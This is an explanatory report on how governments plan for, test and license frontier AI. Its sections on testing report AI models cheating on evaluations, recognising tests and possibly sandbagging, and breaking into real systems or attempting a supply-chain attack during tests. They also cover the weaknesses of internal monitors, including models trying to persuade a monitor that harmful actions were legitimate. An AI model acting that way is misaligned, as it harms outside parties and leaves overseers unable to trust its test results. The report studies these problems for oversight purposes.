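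It is harder to tell whether Chinese leaders are also planning for AGI, partly because the Chinese term is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of top leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as the model behind a chatbot. Beijing's city government used the term the following month in measures that mainly supported large language models.

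Some Chinese companies state their ambitions more clearly. DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models, says it aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of building superintelligence. The government could support these ambitions privately, and a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan. But the published targets are for diffusion, the marathon that RAND described, and they guide the work of thousands of officials.

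### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have by law put their leaders in charge of AI policy. In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung chairs the National AI Strategy Committee. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, authorises the committee to decide national AI policy and requires the science ministry to produce a new basic plan every three years. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China.

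The South Korean act also requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Its implementing rules set the threshold at 10^26 calculations during training. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine of that size hardly deters a company that can afford to train such a model, so compliance depends mostly on the company's goodwill and concern for its reputation.

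Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created an AI Strategic Headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. This membership solves the problem of departmental boundaries, but the full cabinet is poorly suited to examining a model's test results. The government adopted its first basic plan that December, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the act contains no fines, so they rely on companies to cooperate.

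Neither act defines AGI, but both could be useful if it arrived because they already establish who calls meetings and which ministry writes the plan. These arrangements are worth having even if AGI never arrives. South Korea's compute threshold would also cover many frontier models, but as training becomes more efficient, important models will gradually fall below it.

### Reports and the power to act

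Among these bodies, only the Pentagon's committee has a legal mandate that names AGI. Those with the most senior leaders, such as heads of government, have little direct power over AI companies.

| Body or programme | Who leads | What it can order | Next date | Is AGI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Director of national intelligence | Little, except through its members' own agencies | 12 February 2027 | Unclear, as its name covers all AI |
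| AI Futures Steering Committee (US) | Deputy defence secretary and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Policy within the Pentagon | 31 January 2027 | Yes |
| Cabinet committee on AI (UK) | Prime minister | Government departments | G20 presidency in 2027 | Burnham's announcement warned of self-improving AI |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Documents, evaluations and fines | Powers in force since August 2026 | No, the law covers general-purpose AI |
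| AI Plus (China) | State Council | Ministries and provinces | Targets for 2027 and 2030 | Chinese term is ambiguous |
| National AI Strategy Committee (South Korea) | President | National AI policy | A new plan every three years | Not in the act |
| AI Strategic Headquarters (Japan) | Prime minister | Ministries | None in the act | Not in the act |

Critics often say that task forces produce reports nobody has to follow. This criticism could apply to the Super Intelligence Force, whose main tasks for the 120 days are to consult, commission a study and make recommendations. Curi doubts that streamlining existing work without new legislation will satisfy Americans who are increasingly anxious about AI. The EU's response to the Draghi report also supports the criticism. A year after the report's publication, the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank in Brussels, found that the EU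 had fully carried out only 43 of the 383 recommendations, about 11%.

Kupor's defence is that legislation would be worse, because a law based on what officials know today might soon be obsolete and could have unintended effects. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, as the South Korean example suggests. It is much weaker against a law that specifies who may demand a test or delay a release and leaves the technical details to regulators, because someone will still have to make those decisions as the models improve.

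Some commissions do change who has power. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve American cyber defence, published its report in March 2020. Congress put about two dozen of the commission's recommendations into the next defence authorisation act, including one for a national cyber director in the White House. Cairncross now holds that post and helps run the Super Intelligence Force's working group on the accord. Four of the commission's members were serving legislators who could turn their own advice into law, an advantage the Force lacks.

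If the Force's advice leads only to an executive order, the order will be quick to adopt but easy to revoke. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

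## How governments test the most advanced models

Now that Biden's executive order has been revoked, US officials get early access to a model only if its developer agrees. UK officials also need the developer's agreement, while testers in the European Union have a legal right of access.

### The testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, tests leading models before their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. No act of Parliament gives it powers over developers, so it relies on research partnerships and on memoranda of understanding between the government and companies. AISI lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere among its partners. Some recruits may need Developed Vetting, the British clearance for regular work with top-secret material, according to an AISI job advertisement.

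The American testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and added "Super Intelligence" to its name after Trump's September order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under its official mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Agency runs the classified cyber tests. The mandate gives no staff number, so it is hard to judge how many models the centre could examine at once.

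OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can use. In July 2026, it and AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. About a week after the model's release, the two bodies reported that it trailed the best American models at hacking, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

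The EU AI Office's right of access extends to a model's source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides testing.

The Asian institutes are smaller and depend mostly on cooperation. Japan's is part of a public agency for information technology, South Korea's is part of a state research institute, and Singapore's is part of a university centre. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a legal basis. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and laboratories, rather than a single testing agency. Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to an international network of testing bodies, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods.

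### A test from start to finish

The institutes keep much of their work on weapons secret, because a good test of whether a model can help build a virus would itself be useful to somebody building one. Tests of persuasion are safer to publish. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities, gives a full account of four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

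Testers first choose a capability that could do harm, such as persuasion. A very persuasive model could help a government spread disinformation or a criminal run scams. It could also talk its overseers into trusting it, which is why persuasion matters to people worried about losing control of AI.

The testers then need a task they can score. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between the two groups.

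The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A vague instruction can make a strong model look weak. The team told several models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to fill the conversation with information, because earlier research had found this to be the most persuasive approach.

A model's score means little without a comparison to skilled people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology. Hackenburg's team recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. AI beat the debaters and every other group, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

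| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The team then looked for conditions in which people could win. They gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a debater. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under these limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

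A final experiment used real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

How testers report a result affects how much a minister can trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results, and they followed up with participants in September 2026. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither effect on donations had lasted. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts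 in text, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election.

### What a test can miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because a pass proves the ability but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompt, tools and computing power it was given. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that cheap tests could lead policymakers to underestimate a model and that the most informative tests may be expensive.

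Testers are also running out of hard tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software problems. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR had to rely on other evidence to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". This is a problem for governments, which often most want assurance that a model cannot do something.

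Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. A model that finds the answer file, for example, may be credited with breaking into a system it never broke into. Testers can catch some of this cheating by reading the transcripts, but a long test produces far more text than a person can read.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name and identified a staff member. A model with that kind of information could behave well only when watched, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the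 company believes.

Tests can also do damage. During a routine cyber evaluation by AISI in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). MLex reported that the institute changed its testing procedures as a result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test connected Claude models to the open internet and they broke into real systems. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four.

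A test before release comes too late for a model that a company is already using internally. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model at launch. That seems right, since a company could run a dangerous model for months without releasing it, but such assessments require far more access than most government testers have.

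### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of 15 July. Outside experts at METR reviewed that argument in October 2026 with Anthropic's cooperation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it.

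The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarises the reviewers' objections in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards and training contributed little. They did not expect Anthropic's methods to detect a high risk reliably. The company had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could get past its internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the benchmark a poor measure of this, partly because it did not cover attempts to convince the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents involved such attempts.

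Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report. They could check its reasoning, look for missing threats and read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they could not watch the monitoring system at work or follow a model through training. For those, they largely had to trust the company's description. After reading the withheld examples, they thought two ways AI might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and let testers attack the monitoring system from end to end.

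Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company has an obvious conflict of interest when it sets its own threshold and then judges whether it has crossed it. METR's disagreement is useful, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

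### Public testers and private auditors

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team can use the company's internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk staff do. The team has six members, 春夏冬 reports, and cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can still remove certain kinds of confidential information and has the final say on which information qualifies.

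The company compares this to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

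Private testing can also be limited. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, unpaid and with ten business days of access. Much of its evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, came from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. Anthropic says governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay for outside evaluation. Neither funding source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work.

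Government testers don't need fees from developers, and their staff with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons. AISI has also begun testing frontier companies' internal monitors by attacking them, much as METR recommended for Anthropic. But civil-service pay and vetting make it hard to hire quickly from an industry that pays far more, even with AISI's exemptions. And without a legal right of access, a public tester that embarrasses a company may not get to test its next model.

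Public ownership does not guarantee independence either. The American centre's mandate also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A centre with those duties may be reluctant to report that a leading American model is dangerous, and secrecy makes that reluctance harder to spot. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge their work. Cotra, who works as an evaluator, accepts that trade secrets will limit what they can publish. Evaluators can publish even less about classified tests.

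Government and private testers could make up for each other's weaknesses. A state can compel access, protect secrets and fund the work, while private specialists can supply skills that the state struggles to hire. The AI Act already allows for this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to examine a model, even if its developer has not invited them.

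## Government review of new models, from voluntary access to licensing

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the authority to delay its release. Governments can seek that authority in several ways, which differ in what happens when a company refuses to delay. Under a voluntary scheme, the company faces no official consequences. A disclosure law lets it release the model if it publishes what it knows about the risks. A halting order lets an official stop a particular model after finding a danger. Licensing goes further by forbidding release until an authority approves, so the model stays blocked if the authority never decides.

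### Early access under the June order

The current American scheme comes from section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to set up the scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks. If the model passes a threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let operators of important infrastructure use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before criminals get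 hold of it.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. A company that also gave its partners four weeks before the public release would add about two months to its schedule. Only hacking ability counts towards the designation, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

The order sets no penalty for declining to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other models.

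The last clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

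### Approval without a licensing law

On 12 June the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad, but these ended public access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had told the government who they were, and said officials had asked for the limit. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

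The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. The description fits the GPT-5.6 case, in which a company waited for officials to let it sell a finished product. The practice seems to have lasted into December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new Senate bill that requires approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. A developer can still refuse a White House request, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

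This system lacks protections that ordinary licensing would give companies. Developers cannot read the standards in advance unless officials choose to share them. By its own terms, the June order creates no rights enforceable in court, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. The think tank describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but outsiders have little way to tell a justified refusal from a political one when the standard is secret.

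### Pledges and an industry regulator

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. At its announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Accord's most concrete pledge is to hire outside safety auditors. The Super Intelligence Force has since set a deadline of 31 December, which a company can meet by signing a contract. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors may see, which standard they apply and how much they may publish. Hiring an auditor that only checks whether staff followed the company's own rules would satisfy the pledge, but it would not show whether those rules were adequate.

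Public promises can still have some legal force. If a company falsely announced that independent auditors had examined its models, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception. But this works best when the promise is precise, and companies can word their promises vaguely. The pledges also don't bind companies that did not sign them. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, which has an agreement to let the Commerce Department test its models, or any Chinese developer.

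Jay Clayton, the Force's chair, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would be a more permanent arrangement. The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

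An AI body founded on the Accord alone would have no such backing. A company that disliked a ruling could resign and keep releasing models. If the members agreed to hold a model back, they could also face an antitrust suit, since competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they sell. A body with six members might depend on each of them for a sixth of its budget, so expelling one could reduce its income far more than expelling a small broker reduces FINRA's.

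Even a law modelled on FINRA's would need a public agency to supervise the private body it empowered. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not allow a private body to put a company out of business without government supervision. A private AI body that could block a model's release would probably face the same challenge.

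Self-regulation has advantages in speed and expertise, because an industry body can change a technical rule in weeks and hire experts at industry salaries. It would probably work well where companies share an interest, such as in exchanging information about attackers, but it is much less likely to make one of them give up a profitable launch.

### The laws already in place

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release the model, they must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. A violation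 can cost up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with California's as measures centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A Californian company can therefore release a model that its own report describes as risky, as long as it follows its framework. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify*, argues that the way California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

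The Californian and New York laws both define a catastrophe as harm from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June left this condition out. The omission could affect whether many separate crimes count together as a catastrophe. If a model helped 1,000 fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the usual threshold for a catastrophe, but no single theft would come near that threshold.

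The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can already enforce these duties, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's late 2025 proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses did not change these dates.

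European law does not require approval before release either. Developers that signed the AI Act's voluntary code of practice agreed to send the AI Office a report on each high-risk model, but they do not have to wait for a reply before releasing it. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. Levi and colleagues call the American order light-touch compared with the European rules. That is true on paper, but OpenAI waited for permission from the US government that EU law would not have required.

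### Three bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want a law requiring approval before release, an idea that predates the June order. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme. It did not pass. By early December 2026 there were three more detailed proposals, known as FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

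Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. The bill sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations into tiers, with the heaviest duties for "very large" developers, which have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies qualify.

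Each of them would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to assess whether a developer controls catastrophic risks well enough. The developer would have to let its verifier see unredacted records at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "well enough" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a model that promised $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $10 billion.

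A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it on a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime. The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out using export controls for that purpose.

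Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers FRONTIER the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so methods can change as models do. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The revised bill, like MONITOR and SAFE, leaves stronger state laws in force, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

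Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It also relies on independent verifiers, but it adds a true licence, because developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

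Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE bill in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

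SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with automated AI research. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A more cautious proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct the centre to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

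None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats then take control of Congress, which should improve the bills' chances, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### One model under each set of rules

A hypothetical American company has trained a model called Osprey with 3 × 10^26 operations. Osprey is good enough at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations to pass the NSA's threshold. The company earns and spends enough to fall into FRONTIER's top tier, and plans to give Osprey to its first outside users on 1 March 2027. In this example, all the bills have passed and taken full effect, although in reality they could not have done so by then.

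| Rules | What happens before release | Who can stop Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Government access from 30 January, if the company agrees | Nobody under the order itself, but the Commerce Department could try export controls |
| Accord | An auditor hired by the company may examine its safety work | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The company publishes a safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody in advance |
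| EU AI Act | The company tests the model and reduces its risks | The European Commission, within the EU |
| FRONTIER (July text) | A licensed verifier assesses the company's controls | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| MONITOR | An independent verifier assesses the model and the regulator decides | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards | The commerce secretary |

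The company might never release Osprey, because it could be worth more as a researcher helping to design the next model. The June order ties its access window to a planned release, so the window would never open, though the company could still ask the NSA to assess a model under development. The EU's duties mostly apply to models on the market. MONITOR requires approval at release, so Osprey could work inside the company for years without it. California would receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment. Under the July FRONTIER text, the company's framework would have to cover internal use, and the secretary could restrict that use in an emergency. Only SAFE would have government evaluators test Osprey before it started work. This is probably the most important difference between the bills, because a company can automate AI research without selling anything.

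If the company published Osprey's weights instead, safeguards would have to come before release, because the company could not retrieve copies that strangers had downloaded. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could stop a model running on the company's own computers within minutes, but it would do almost nothing about an open-weight one. A European recall would have the same weakness, although the EU applies its full systemic-risk duties to open-weight models before release. The case for approval in advance is therefore much stronger for open weights.

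A Chinese equivalent of Osprey would be the hardest case. Its developer would have little reason to volunteer for the NSA's tests, so American officials would examine the model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3. The July FRONTIER text covers any developer doing business in American interstate or foreign commerce, and the EU Act covers anyone who offers a model in Europe. Both would apply on paper, but a fine works only against a company with customers or property within the regulator's reach. Officials could tell American cloud companies not to host the model, which would keep most businesses from using it but wouldn't stop a hacker with a few rented chips.

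### What licensing could get wrong

Critics of licensing often worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. Companies already help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, close to the thresholds in FRONTIER. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised changes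 after other safety advocates also objected.

FRONTIER's heaviest duties fall on about five very rich companies, and a start-up would not need a verifier, so the common worry that licences shut out small competitors has little force here. A more serious danger is that verifiers will be lenient with companies that can hire a different verifier. A similar conflict of interest arose in aviation when the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

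Under the July FRONTIER text, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a proper remedy. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. These safeguards are useful, but a verifier would lose its licence only after the failure, which may be too late if the risk is catastrophic.

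SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on the companies for business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues for government evaluators, on practical grounds. Because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that does not exist yet. However, government evaluators answer to politicians, and a president could press them to favour a friendly company. Published standards and a right to go to court, both missing from current American practice, would make such pressure harder to hide.

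If review delays a model by a month, the company loses sales and everyone else loses whatever good the model would have done in that time. Delay can also hurt security, because defenders need strong models too. Companies object to the burden of review as well as the wait. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan.

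Much of this depends on what the law allows when a review runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which the Commerce Department's centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. The institute concluded that such a review constrains developers only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. If the law instead forbids release until the review is finished, a shortage of government staff can delay the company's release. One possible remedy comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, in return for target dates for decisions. With so few frontier companies, the fees needed to fund enough AI evaluators would be tiny compared with the cost of training a model.

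Trusted-partner access also reduces the harm to defenders, since a hospital or power company can use the model while the public waits. The longest delays may come from Congress. The commerce secretary would get SAFE's halting powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start 18 months after enactment, or in January 2029 if Congress passed the bill in July 2027. FRONTIER's July text gives companies a year to publish their frameworks. Both timetables are too slow for anyone who expects automated AI research in 2027.

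Opponents also argue that American rules would help China, because a company in California would have to wait for its regulator while a competitor in Beijing carried on. The effect depends on the type of rule. A 30-day review would delay releases by a month without slowing research, because the company's engineers could keep working on the next model. The delay would use up only part of the American lead, and the government could use the new model in the meantime.

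A limit on the pace of development is different because the lost time adds up. Suppose American companies had a six-month lead and a rule limited them to 80% of the speed of their Chinese rivals. They would lose a month of their lead every five months and all of it in two and a half years. Most supporters of such limits accept that one country should not impose them alone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. If that effort led to an agreement, SAFE would give the US government the power to carry out its side. Using that power without an agreement would be risky because the effect on the American lead would depend on how fast China was moving.

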